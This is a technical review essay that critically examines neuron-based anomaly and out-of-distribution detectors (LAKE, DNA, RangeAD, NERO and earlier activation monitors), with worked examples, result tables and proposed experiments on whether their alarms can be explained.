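Li and colleagues concluded that LAKE's neurons represent a universal concept of anomaly. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot of what they call neuronal fingerprints from five kinds of product, including bottles and cables. t-SNE draws long lists of numbers as points on a page and is designed to place similar lists close together. Groups that differ clearly often form separate clusters, although the distances between clusters can be misleading. In this plot, the points from different products were thoroughly mixed.

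The plot compares bottles with cables, but a concept of anomaly should separate faulty products from good ones. To support the claim, the plot would have to show faulty bottles and faulty cables near each other and away from the good ones. On its own, overlap between bottles and cables could equally mean that the channels represent contrast, texture or anything else the two products share. LAKE selects the channels using only good products, so there is little reason to think they represent anomaly rather than one of these alternatives.

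It would be simpler to count the channels that the lists for bottles and cables share. Two random lists of 100 would share about ten. If the real lists shared 90, the same channels would clearly matter for both products, but that might still be because those channels vary on everything.

Results on Brain-AD, a collection of brain scans, don't establish a universal concept of anomaly either. LAKE's image-level AUROC was 87.4%, compared with 80.8% for VisualAD using CLIP and 87.1% for VisualAD using DINOv2. VisualAD was trained on industrial products and, unlike LAKE, had seen no normal brain scans. LAKE ranks the channels again for each new set of normal images, so a good result on brain scans shows that the procedure transfers to medicine, but not that the same channels work there. The claim of a universal concept would be much stronger if the 100 channels chosen from photographs of bottles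 also detected abnormal scans.

### A related study that switched neurons off

LAKE does not appear to have been independently replicated. The closest study, *DNA* (Dou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), shares four authors with LAKE and is about detecting AI-generated images. *DNA* argues that pre-trained networks already contain dormant neurons that can distinguish real images from fake ones. Its evidence is stronger than LAKE's in some respects, because its experiments included switching off the selected neurons.

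They choose neurons using labelled real and fake images. At each layer of CLIP, they train a simple classifier on one vector that summarises the whole image. Each coordinate k of that vector then receives the score

Sₖ = |gₖ × aₖ × wₖ|

where aₖ is its average activation, wₖ is its weight in the classifier, and gₖ measures how sensitive the classifier's error is to it. A coordinate needs all three to be large to score highly. They sort the scores from several middle layers, cut the list where the curve bends most sharply, and train a detector on the coordinates before the cut. On GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators, the detector averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the best earlier method in their table.

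LAKE tested its selected neurons by masking them in a CLIP-based detector and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from masking other neurons. One comparison used random neurons. Another used unselected neurons with activations of similar size, to check whether the selected neurons mattered only because their activations were large.

| Neurons masked | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
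| None | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| Random | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Unselected, similar activations | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Selected | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The fall in accuracy from 93.1% to 65.1% shows that this detector relied heavily on the selected neurons. Average precision fell much less. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose two real images score 1 and 2, two fakes score 8 and 9, and the threshold is 5. If masking subtracts 5 from every score, the detector classifies all four images as real and its accuracy drops to 50%, but both fakes still score higher than both real images. Masking probably had a similar effect here, moving many scores across the threshold while the remaining neurons still separated most fakes from real images.

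Dou and colleagues also tested detection using random neurons that included none of the selected ones. On images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy was 89.25%, compared with 98.4% for the selected neurons. In this test, random neurons could largely replace the selected ones, which Dou and colleagues call irreplaceable.

They also tested whether CLIP had simply learned to recognise AI images during its original training. They applied the method to ResNet-50, a network trained only on ImageNet, which predates modern image generators, and reached an average precision of 95.4%. This supports the idea that networks learn useful information about fakes from ordinary photographs. But the method needed labelled fakes to find that information, so the study can't show that LAKE's ranking, which uses only normal images, finds neurons with a comparable role.

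### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to replace LAKE's 100 channels with the other 924. Pixel-level AUROC would be the better measure, since the text score could keep the image-level result high. If it fell close to 50%, information about defects would be concentrated in the 100, as Li and colleagues believe. If it stayed near 94%, the 100 would be sufficient but not necessary. The forgery results suggest the score would fall somewhere in between.

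An engineer could also rank the channels on photographs of dogs and streets, then use the top 100 to inspect bottles. If those channels worked as well as the ones chosen from good bottles, LAKE would be selecting channels that vary on any image. If they did much worse, the ranking would reflect something specific to the product.

The comparison with random channels needs many draws. If a thousand draws all scored between 78% and 85%, chance could not explain LAKE's 94.7%, but if several reached 94%, LAKE's list would not be special. Rescaling the random channels to vary as much as the top 100 would also help. If that closed the gap, the top channels' advantage would come from how much they vary.

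The 100 least variable channels are also worth testing, because the researchers dismiss them as dormant or irrelevant. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, directions with little variance in the training data contributed almost nothing to classification, but unfamiliar images varied more along them than ordinary images did. A direction can therefore be of little use for a network's normal task and still reveal an anomaly. On MVTec AD, Rippel and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 89.6% using about 16 of 272 directions, which together held only 0.01% of the variance. A detector in *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) also looks for anomalies outside the main directions of normal variation, which it calculates separately for each group of similar patches.

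These studies used directions that mix channels, so CLIP's least variable channels could still be useless. For a fair test, the engineer would need to subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise, small but unusual changes in a channel would hardly affect the distance.

Comparing the first 100 principal components with the top 100 channels would test the theory behind LAKE, which assumes that CLIP's channels are uncorrelated. If the theory is right, both sets should give almost the same AUROC. A large difference in either direction would mean the assumption is wrong or that something other than variance makes the channels useful.

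Random rotations could show whether CLIP's own channels matter. The engineer would apply the same random rotation to every patch vector, keep any 100 of the new coordinates and run LAKE on those. Each new coordinate mixes all 1,024 channels, so 100 of them preserve distances between vectors fairly well, even when a few channels hold most of the variance. If LAKE reached 94% with these coordinates, good detection would not depend on selecting individual neurons. A much lower score would be evidence that the original channels matter, but the engineer should also test rotated coordinates ranked by variance, so that both versions use the same selection rule.

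None of these tests explains an individual alarm. To do that, the engineer could split each flagged patch's distance by channel and compare the channels' shares across MVTec AD's 73 types of defect. The shares would help an inspector work out what was wrong if scratches consistently involved one group of channels and missing parts another, on products not used to find the groups. If the same three channels dominated for scratches, missing parts and false alarms, the inspector would learn nothing about the flagged bottle from knowing which channels they were.

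## RangeAD and alarms from neurons outside their normal range

LAKE reads the same 100 channels for every bottle. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) introduced a detector that can list the neurons whose activations lie outside their normal range, and this list can differ for every input.

RangeAD, by Hinkamp and colleagues, is an add-on that flags anomalies using the activations of a neural network already running for some other job, such as sorting customer records or recognising sounds. Many organisations instead run a separate anomaly detector beside such a network. The idea for RangeAD came from dead neurons, which are ReLU neurons that always output zero because their sums are no longer positive for any input. More generally, the researchers reason that the weights and the training data confine every neuron to some range of values, and that an input pushing many neurons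 out of their ranges is probably abnormal.

### Counting the neurons

Once the network has learned its ordinary job, an engineer passes normal examples through it and records what each neuron outputs. The neuron's normal interval runs from the σ quantile of these outputs to the 1 − σ quantile. With σ = 1% and 1,000 normal examples, it leaves out roughly the ten lowest outputs and the ten highest. The anomaly score of a new input x is then

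s(x) = the number of neurons whose activation for x lies outside their interval

Suppose three neurons have the intervals 0 to 4, −1 to 1 and 2 to 6, and a new input gives them the activations 5, 0.5 and 1.9. The first and third activations are outside their intervals, so the score is 2. The third is only 0.1 below its interval, but it adds as much to the score as an activation of −50 would.

In the main tests on tabular data, the largest network has 1,000 neurons in each of the two layers that RangeAD reads, or 2,000 in all. Each neuron is outside its interval for about 2% of normal inputs, 1% at each end, so a normal input puts an average of 40 neurons (2,000 × 0.02) outside their intervals. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a set fraction of the neurons are outside their intervals, and they used 10%, or 200 neurons, when they measured false alarms.

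How wide that margin is depends on whether the neurons vary together. If they were independent, the count for normal inputs would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3. A count of 200 would then be about 25 standard deviations above the average, so the alarm would almost never sound for a normal input.

If the 2,000 neurons instead consisted of eight independent groups of 250 identical neurons, the average count would still be 40. But whenever one group left its interval, all 250 neurons would leave together and set off the alarm. The chance that at least one of the eight groups does so on a normal input, causing a false alarm, is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. No pattern of correlation could raise this rate above 20%, because if more than a fifth of normal inputs had counts of 200 or more, the average would exceed 40.

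Real networks lie somewhere between these cases, but there is reason to expect strong correlations. If a table has 30 columns, all 1,000 neurons in the first layer compute weighted sums of the same 30 numbers. One very large number in one column can push every neuron that gives that column much weight outside its normal range. A count of 260 might therefore come from one typing error, or from 20 columns that are each slightly odd. An operator who treated the 260 neurons as 260 separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident, since the count depends partly on how many neurons respond to the same thing.

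### Older and newer neuron monitors

Such monitors predate RangeAD by several years. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded only whether each ReLU neuron was on or off. For every class, their monitor stored the patterns produced by correctly classified training images. It raised a warning when a new image's pattern differed from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than γ neurons. For example, the patterns 1011 and 1001 differ in one neuron.

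They tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6% of the images, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. A flagged image was then about three times as likely to be an error, but the monitor flagged only about one in six of the network's errors, because 31.66% of 0.6% is about 0.19% of all images.

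Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the size of the activations. They grouped similar training images within each class and stored every neuron's lowest and highest values in each group as a box. The monitor rejects an image if its activations fall outside all the boxes of its predicted class. In their small example, one class has a box from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second, so the monitor would reject an image with activations 0.02 and 0.45. A single neuron outside its range can therefore cause a rejection, whereas RangeAD needs many neurons out of range to raise an alarm.

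Henzinger and colleagues also tested "octagons", which add limits on pairs of neurons. If two neurons always rise together, a limit on their difference can catch an input that raises only one of them, even when both values are within their own ranges. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds and did worse than plain boxes on four layers, which took 2 seconds.

Counting neurons outside their bounds also predates RangeAD. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes an earlier method that raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

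A single interval also can't represent gaps. Suppose a neuron is near 0 for cats and near 10 for dogs. The value 5 is inside its range, although no normal image ever produced it. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, dealt with this by estimating how common each value was in training. A neuron scores

min(κ, r) / r

where κ is the probability density of its current state in the training data and r is the density that counts as fully familiar. The detector averages these scores over all the neurons and rejects inputs with a low average. The state combines the neuron's activation with a gradient that measures its influence on the classifier's output, so a large activation that hardly affects the output counts as less active. The method beat 21 earlier ones across three image benchmarks. Hinkamp and colleagues cite none of this work.

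*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as RangeAD, turns the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues into a graded score. The score is the smallest number of bounds the input breaks in any box of the predicted class, which is how many bounds an engineer would have to loosen before the monitor accepted the input. The paper also defines a version that adds up how far the input is beyond each bound, so a neuron 50 outside its range contributes more than one 0.1 outside.

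### RangeAD on tables, images and sound

Hinkamp and colleagues tested RangeAD on 12 tabular datasets, on subjects such as baseball, housing and the condition of trees. Each had at least 30 columns and several normal classes, and they kept only datasets on which their classifiers reached at least 70% accuracy. RangeAD had a higher mean AUROC than all 18 other detectors, whether the network had 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. Its lowest mean across the three sizes was 79%, compared with 76% for the best of the other detectors, an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce normal inputs, so a poor reproduction suggests an anomaly.

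RangeAD was also the fastest, taking about 2 milliseconds for scoring, compared with 3.7 for the next fastest method. This excludes the classifier's own running time, because the classifier would be running anyway.

For images, RangeAD used a transformer trained on ImageNet to distinguish ordinary photographs from animal optical illusions and from astronomy pictures. For sound, it used a network trained for the experiment on recordings of city noises, with gunshots as the anomaly. The comparison methods were the autoencoder; isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits of the data separate an input from the rest; and DeepSVDD, which learns a space in which normal inputs lie close to a centre.

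| Anomalies | RangeAD, σ = 1% | RangeAD, σ = 0.1% | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| Astronomy pictures | 96.3% | 95.9% | 49.8% | 18.6% | 67.6% |
| Gunshots | 88.0% | 91.4% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

RangeAD did much better than the autoencoder and DeepSVDD on astronomy pictures, but the comparison favored it. RangeAD used a network already trained on ImageNet, while memory limits restricted the other two methods to a tenth of the normal images that RangeAD used. The autoencoder's score of 18.6% means that it usually rated astronomy pictures as more normal than ordinary photographs, perhaps because a mostly black picture is easy to reproduce.

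The figures in the table for images come from 17,664 neurons inside the transformer's blocks, each with its own nonlinearity. When RangeAD used 4,416 channels at the ends of the blocks instead, its AUROC on astronomy pictures fell from 96.3% to 90.9% with σ = 1%. This drop is consistent with units in a privileged basis being more useful, but there were also four times as many neurons as channels.

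Hinkamp and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 10 neurons to 3,000 on the tabular data. The AUROC rose steeply at first, peaked at 750 neurons and then fell slightly. The classifiers also became more accurate as they grew. Wider networks may detect anomalies better because they have learned more about the data, or simply because RangeAD has more intervals to check.

### Networks that have learned nothing

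Hinkamp and colleagues also measured RangeAD's AUROC on the tabular data before training and after every pass through the classifier's training data. Before training, the network's weights were random, and only the intervals came from the data. RangeAD still had a higher average AUROC than almost all the rival detectors with all three sizes of network.

The RangeAD paper concludes that the feature spaces inside neural networks are "intrinsically good indicators for anomalies". This conclusion goes much further than the test of LAKE with random channels, because those channels still came from a trained CLIP model.

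The earlier example of two values that are always equal in normal data shows how random weights can help. Suppose the normal rows of a table are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the anomaly is (3, 1), which checking each column separately would miss. A neuron with the random weights 0.9 and −0.7 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the normal rows and 2.0 for the anomaly, which is far outside its normal range. A neuron with the weights 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1, 2 and 3 for the normal rows and 2 for the anomaly, so it misses the anomaly. But among hundreds of random neurons, many will resemble the first one. The information that the columns should be equal is in the neurons' intervals, not in their random weights.

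Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the detector PRISM entirely on this principle in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* PRISM passes the data through a network with fixed random weights and measures how far the result is from the centre of the normal data. The distance takes correlations into account, so ten neurons that always move together count roughly as one. Across 47 tabular datasets, PRISM had a mean AUROC of 86.4%, the highest of the 15 detectors tested, but its lead over the best of the trained detectors was too small to be statistically significant.

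PRISM also works on photographs, with an image-level AUROC of 92.9% and a pixel-level AUROC of 96.2% on MVTec AD. LAKE reached 94.7% and 93.7%. The comparison is uneven because PRISM used all the normal training images and LAKE used only 64 per product. Still, a network that has never learned from any image can outline defects about as well as one trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector draws on knowledge in its neurons.

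### The model-randomisation test

Researchers had already used random weights to check explanations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied heat maps that are meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. Their model-randomisation test has three steps:

1. Make a heat map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and make the heat map again.
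3. Compare the two.

Everything the network learned is in its weights. If replacing those weights hardly changes the heat map, the map can't explain anything the network learned, however convincing it looks.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a large image classifier block by block, starting from the output. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. People looking at such a map could easily mistake the outline of a bird for the network's reason for classifying the image as a bird.

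*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, maps from Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Passing or failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't show whether a method is sensitive to the model in general.

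In the RangeAD experiment, Hinkamp and colleagues randomised the weights, as in the second step of this test, but they measured detection, whereas Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations. The RangeAD result shows that good detection from neurons need not depend on learned concepts. The untrained networks also detected anomalies well, though they had learned nothing about housing or baseball, so RangeAD's good detection doesn't show that it understands either subject.

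The trained network's alarms may still depend on what it learned, because a trained and an untrained network could flag the same row for different reasons. To find out, an engineer could trace each network's alarms back to the table's columns and check whether the same columns led to the alarm in both. Comparing the neurons directly would be less informative, because training changes what each neuron computes.

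*PISCES* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual space weather, suggests that two detectors can perform about equally well even though their scores have different explanations. Untrained networks reached an average precision of 0.337 and trained ones 0.306, but a decomposition ordered its components differently in the trained and untrained networks.

### What training adds

Other results suggest that training still helped. RangeAD's AUROC rose during training for all three network sizes, which Hinkamp and colleagues expected because they thought the ranges would become more meaningful as the classifier improved. In Yi and colleagues' comparison on photographs, the best detectors with pre-trained features reached 99.2% on MVTec AD and 98.2% on VisA, while PRISM reached 92.9% and 87.3%. In the space-weather study, trained networks had lower average precision than untrained ones but caught about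 twice as many events once thresholds had been set (20.1% against 10.3%).

So what a network has learned probably does contribute to some alarms, but an average AUROC doesn't show which ones. If an untrained network scores 92.9% and a trained one 99.2%, learned features may have been needed to detect a small share of the anomalies, while random features would have been enough for the rest.

Learning may matter most when anomalies resemble normal inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested which layers of a classifier to monitor, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They started with the layer just before the output and added earlier ones. For very different images, such as digits and textures, the AUROC rose from 83.5% to 89.9% with the last four convolutional layers they tried. For photographs of similar kinds of object, it fell from 79.6% to 76.2%. They explain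 that early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which similar photographs share, while later layers reflect the distinctions the classifier learned to make.

This is only indirect evidence, because early layers aren't the same as untrained ones. But RangeAD's image tests used astronomy pictures and optical illusions, which differ obviously from everyday photographs, and Hinkamp and colleagues tested untrained networks only on tabular data. A harder test would train a network on some dog breeds, test it on images of others, and compare the results with those from a network with random weights.

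### What could an operator learn from the list?

Hinkamp and colleagues claim that RangeAD is accurate and fast, and they suggest it for jobs such as filtering bad inputs and, in future, checking language models for hallucinations. They don't claim that it explains its alarms. But the detector has to identify the out-of-range neurons to count them, so an engineer could easily print a list of them.

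Suppose a bank runs RangeAD on its payments and one payment puts 260 of 2,000 neurons outside their intervals. A list of those 260 neurons shows exactly where the score came from, because each of them added one to it and the others added nothing. By contrast, LAKE's distance can be divided among its channels in several ways, depending on the formula.

The operator would still learn little from reading the list. An entry might show that neuron 412 had an activation of 3.1, above its normal limit of 2.8. But nobody has said what neuron 412 responds to, and one normal payment in a hundred also exceeds that limit. An average normal payment puts 40 neurons on the list, so some of the 260 may well be unrelated to the anomaly, and the list doesn't show which ones.

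The list also doesn't show what would cancel the alarm. With a threshold of 200, the count of out-of-range neurons would have to fall by about 60, so removing one neuron from the count isn't enough. But resetting a neuron in the first layer also changes the inputs to the second layer, which could bring other neurons back into range or push more of them out. An engineer would have to make the change and count again to see whether the alarm stops.

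The engineer can trace a first-layer neuron's activation back to the input columns. Suppose a neuron gives a weight of 2 to the payment's amount and 1 to its hour, with both columns scaled so that the average is 0, and its normal interval is −3 to 3. The suspicious payment has an amount of 4 and an hour of −1, so the activation is 2 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 7, which is outside the interval. With an average amount, it would have been −1, which is inside. If the same were true of most first-layer neurons on the list, the engineer could tell the operator that the amount was the main reason they were there. This sum doesn't work for second-layer neurons, because their inputs have passed through ReLU.

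An operator can check an explanation such as "the amount was unusually large." An untrained network could supply the same explanation, and it could be perfectly faithful, since it would describe how the random weights and the intervals produced the alarm. Adebayo and colleagues similarly think explanations that depend only on a network's architecture are acceptable where the architecture alone is enough to give a useful answer. In this example, though, the useful information is about a column in the table, and the operator would have no reason to care which of the 2,000 neurons carried it.

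## NERO and the contribution of each neuron to a prediction

RangeAD adds one point for every neuron outside its range, whether or not the network's prediction depends on that neuron. NERO, a detector for medical images, instead measures how much each neuron contributes to the prediction. Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) designed it for endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera. A classifier trained on common findings may confidently mislabel a rare disease that was missing from its training data, and the researchers want such images sent to a doctor. They also write that their framework "naturally extends to explainable OOD [out-of-distribution] detection".

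NERO works with an already trained classifier and needs no unfamiliar images. It uses the feature vector just before the output layer. Chhetri and colleagues call the channels of this vector neurons. They tested two networks, ResNet-18, which has 512 of these neurons, and a small transformer called DeiT, which has 384.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

NERO measures each neuron's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, describes LRP as sending a prediction backward through the network to find which inputs supported it. At each step, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each added to that neuron's sum. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

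NERO takes only the first backward step, from the classes to the last layer of neurons. The relevance of neuron j is

r(j) = sum over classes c of [a(j) × w(j, c) / z(c)] × y(c)

where a(j) is the neuron's activation, w(j, c) is its weight for class c, and y(c) is the network's output for that class. z(c) is the class's raw score, the sum of a(k) × w(k, c) over all the neurons plus a constant called the bias. NERO treats the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1.

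Suppose a network has two neurons and two classes, the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach) and the cecum (the start of the large intestine). For one image, the neurons have activations of 2 and 1.

| | Pylorus | Cecum |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 |
| Raw score | 4 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Neuron 1 contributed 2 of the 4 points for the pylorus, so its share of y(pylorus) is 1/2. It contributed −2 to the cecum's total of 2, so its share of y(cecum) is −1. Its relevance therefore depends on whether y is the raw score or the probability.

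### If the output is the raw score

When y(c) equals z(c), the two cancel and the formula becomes

r(j) = a(j) × W(j)

where W(j) is the sum of the weights from neuron j to all the classes. In the example, neuron 1 has a relevance of 2 − 2 = 0, neuron 2 has 1 + 3 = 4, and the bias has 1 + 1 = 2.

Neuron 1 gets a relevance of 0, although it is the reason the network predicted the pylorus. Without it, the cecum would have scored 4 and the pylorus 2. If its activation falls from 2 to 1, the two classes tie at 3, but the three relevances are still 0, 4 and 2.

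Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Adding 5 to both of a neuron's weights would change W(j) but leave every probability unchanged, so W(j) doesn't affect which class the network predicts. With the usual loss for training a classifier, the gradients for the weights leaving one neuron add up to zero. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave W(j) at its starting value, which is normally random in a newly added output layer. Chhetri and colleagues trained with Adam, which can change W(j) when there are three or more classes, but that change doesn't help the network classify anything.

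On this reading, NERO multiplies each activation by a fixed and fairly arbitrary number. That would make it hard to defend the researchers' claim that NERO, unlike methods based purely on activations, accounts for how neurons together contribute to the prediction. The bias would also have the same relevance for every image, because its activation and weights don't change.

### If the output is a probability

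When y(c) is the probability p(c), nothing cancels:

r(j) = a(j) × sum over classes c of w(j, c) × p(c) / z(c)

For the first image, neuron 1 has a relevance of ½ × 0.88 − 1 × 0.12 = 0.32. Neuron 2 has 0.40 and the bias has 0.28, so the total is 1. For the undecided image, the three values are 0, 0.67 and 0.33. Both the neurons' relevance and the bias term now change with the prediction. NERO still uses only the activations and fixed weights, but no fixed rescaling could combine them in the same way.

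Dividing by raw scores can distort the relevances, however. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and neuron 2 has 0.34. The raw scores are 3.34 for the pylorus and 0.02 for the cecum, and the network gives the pylorus a probability of 97%. Dividing the cecum's small probability by 0.02 makes it 50 times larger, and the relevances become −2.91, 1.88 and 2.03. They still add up to 1, but neuron 1's relevance has gone from mildly positive to strongly negative because a very unlikely class, the cecum, has a raw score close to zero. NERO could therefore treat an image as unusual for a reason that has little to do with what the image shows.

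### Which output did NERO use?

Chhetri and colleagues call y the "network predictions", which fits both readings. Other papers on LRP don't settle the question, because their conventions differ. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) starts from the model's output, while *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.

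Chhetri and colleagues probably didn't use raw scores when they plotted the relevance of the bias. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that this relevance had "strong discriminative power" for detecting unfamiliar images. When a reviewer asked how they knew, they replied that they had plotted the relevance of the bias and of the neurons, and that both helped to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, though the bias was no better than the neurons. With raw scores, the relevance of the bias would be constant, so it couldn't separate the images. The final version has a milder claim about the bias and a link to the code, which should show what y is.

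### From relevance to an alarm

NERO calculates the relevance of every neuron for every training image. It then uses PCA to keep only the directions along which relevance varies most. In this reduced space it finds the average position of each class. For a new image x, the score is

S(x) = (D(x) + λ × |r(bias)|) × F(x)

D(x) is the distance from the image to the nearest class average. The number λ puts the bias term on the same scale as the distance. For example, if training images have an average distance of 2 and an average bias relevance of 0.25, then λ is 8 and both terms average 2.

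For each image, NERO computes F(x) by taking the k neurons whose relevance to the prediction is closest to zero and adding up the absolute values of their normalized activations. The researchers reason that the most relevant neurons mainly respond to features of the familiar classes, so signs of something unfamiliar may show up in the others. If y is the raw score, neuron 1 in the example would be among the k neurons chosen for both images, even though it determined the prediction for the first.

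Chhetri and colleagues told the reviewers that values of k between 40% and 60% of the neurons worked well, or roughly 205 to 307 neurons for ResNet-18. They reported results for the best k, which probably makes their figures slightly too high, although performance was stable over a broad range of k.

They also told the reviewers that adding the bias term consistently improved detection, mainly by reducing false positives. They promised to include the comparison in the final version, but the published paper doesn't contain it. Even if the improvement is real, it wouldn't prove that the bias carries information about the image. If r(bias) is constant, λ × |r(bias)| is the average training distance. Suppose that average is 2, and two images have distances of 1 and 3 and F values of 5 and 2. Without the bias term they score 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the second looks more unusual. With it they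 score 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 2 = 10, so the first does. The constant gives F more influence over the ranking, which could improve detection even though the bias term is the same for every image.

### NERO against ten other detectors

The researchers used two collections of about 8,000 endoscopy images each. In Kvasir-v2, the classifier learned three healthy landmarks: the pylorus, the cecum and the Z-line (where the gullet meets the stomach). The other five classes were unfamiliar. In GastroVision, it learned 11 classes of normal and anatomical findings, and the unfamiliar images showed disease or treatment.

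The table gives the reported AUROC and FPR95 for NERO and for the best of ten rivals on each measure. FPR95 is normally the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Network and collection | NERO, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | NERO, FPR95 | Best rival, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 90.8% | 91.8% (ODIN) | 28.8% | 35.4% (ODIN) |
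| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 76.0% | 79.8% (NECO) | 74.3% | 71.6% (NECO) |
| DeiT, Kvasir-v2 | 92.7% | 94.5% (Mahalanobis) | 19.0% | 21.9% (Mahalanobis) |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 82.0% | 77.0% (NECO) | 76.7% | 78.4% (ViM) |

NERO has the best FPR95 in three of the four comparisons but the best AUROC in only one. It is competitive, especially on Kvasir-v2 at the FPR95 threshold. On GastroVision, every detector would accept more than 70% of the unfamiliar images at that threshold with either network, which is far too many for a safety check.

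The table doesn't show that relevance works better than activations. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's activations to the class averages, and with DeiT it has a higher AUROC than NERO on Kvasir-v2 and a lower one on GastroVision. NERO also differs from it in using PCA, the bias term and F. Chhetri and colleagues don't report the most informative comparison, which would change only the distance calculation in NERO, using a(j) in place of r(j). They also don't compare NERO with NCDD, another detector based on distances to class averages. According to *Paper Accepted*, a notice about NCDD's publication, NCDD outperformed existing methods on the same two collections.

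### Tracing an alarm back to single neurons

NERO's relevances are specific to each image, unlike LAKE's fixed list of channels. An engineer could print the relevance of all 512 neurons for a flagged image. But those relevances measure how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's output, not to S(x), the score that NERO calculates afterwards and uses to flag the image.

PCA makes it harder to connect a neuron's relevance to D(x). Suppose NERO keeps a single direction, along which the relevances of two neurons rise and fall together by equal amounts. In a flagged image, the first neuron's relevance is 3 above its class average and the second's is 1 below. The part of this difference along the kept direction is (1, 1), so the squared distance is 2. Each neuron accounts for half of it, even though the first deviated three times as far as the second and in the opposite direction. If the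 deviations were 5 and −5, the distance would be zero, so both neurons could be far from normal without adding anything to D(x).

Multiplying by F also means there is no single answer to how much of the score came from F. Suppose the bracket in the formula for S(x) is typically 4 and F is typically 3, giving a score of 12, while a flagged image has 8 and 6, giving 48. Returning either one to its typical value lowers the score by 24, but returning both lowers it by only 36. A single neuron can affect both the distance and F, and a change in its relevance can move it into or out of the group of k.

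A score that adds up separate reasons avoids this. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the concepts detected in an image break a rule about a traffic sign. The rule has a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the score by that amount.

### What the relevance maps show

Chhetri and colleagues support their claim of explainability with heat maps that compare the pylorus with polyps and the Z-line with ulcerative colitis. For each healthy class, they chose the four channels with the highest relevance. They then used concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that sends relevance back to the pixels through chosen channels only. The maps were bright and concentrated around the landmark in the healthy images, but fainter and more spread out in the unfamiliar images, which NERO had flagged.

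These maps could help a doctor see that the classifier didn't find the usual signs of a pylorus. But the researchers chose the channels because they were highly relevant for healthy images, so almost any other kind of image should produce lower values. For example, a healthy cecum would probably also produce faint maps in the pylorus's top channels. NERO wouldn't necessarily flag it, because it would be close to the average for the cecum.

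The same problem affects their graph of average relevance across all channels. They sorted the channels by average relevance for the healthy class and smoothed the values for the unfamiliar class with a moving average. Because of the sorting, the healthy curve always falls steadily from left to right, while the smoothed curve is likely to look flatter. A curve for a second healthy class would show how much of the difference is due to the class being unfamiliar. One reviewer asked for a comparison across all the classes, particularly unfamiliar ones that resemble healthy ones.

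The maps also leave out much of the score. They cover four channels, while F alone adds up hundreds of the least relevant ones. The researchers told a reviewer that they showed only four to keep the figure clear. The maps also have to trace relevance back to the pixels through attention and skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. NERO itself stops at the last layer because attention and skip connections often disrupt LRP and violate conservation. Adapted versions of LRP exist for these parts of the network, but the researchers don't report checking how faithful their maps are.

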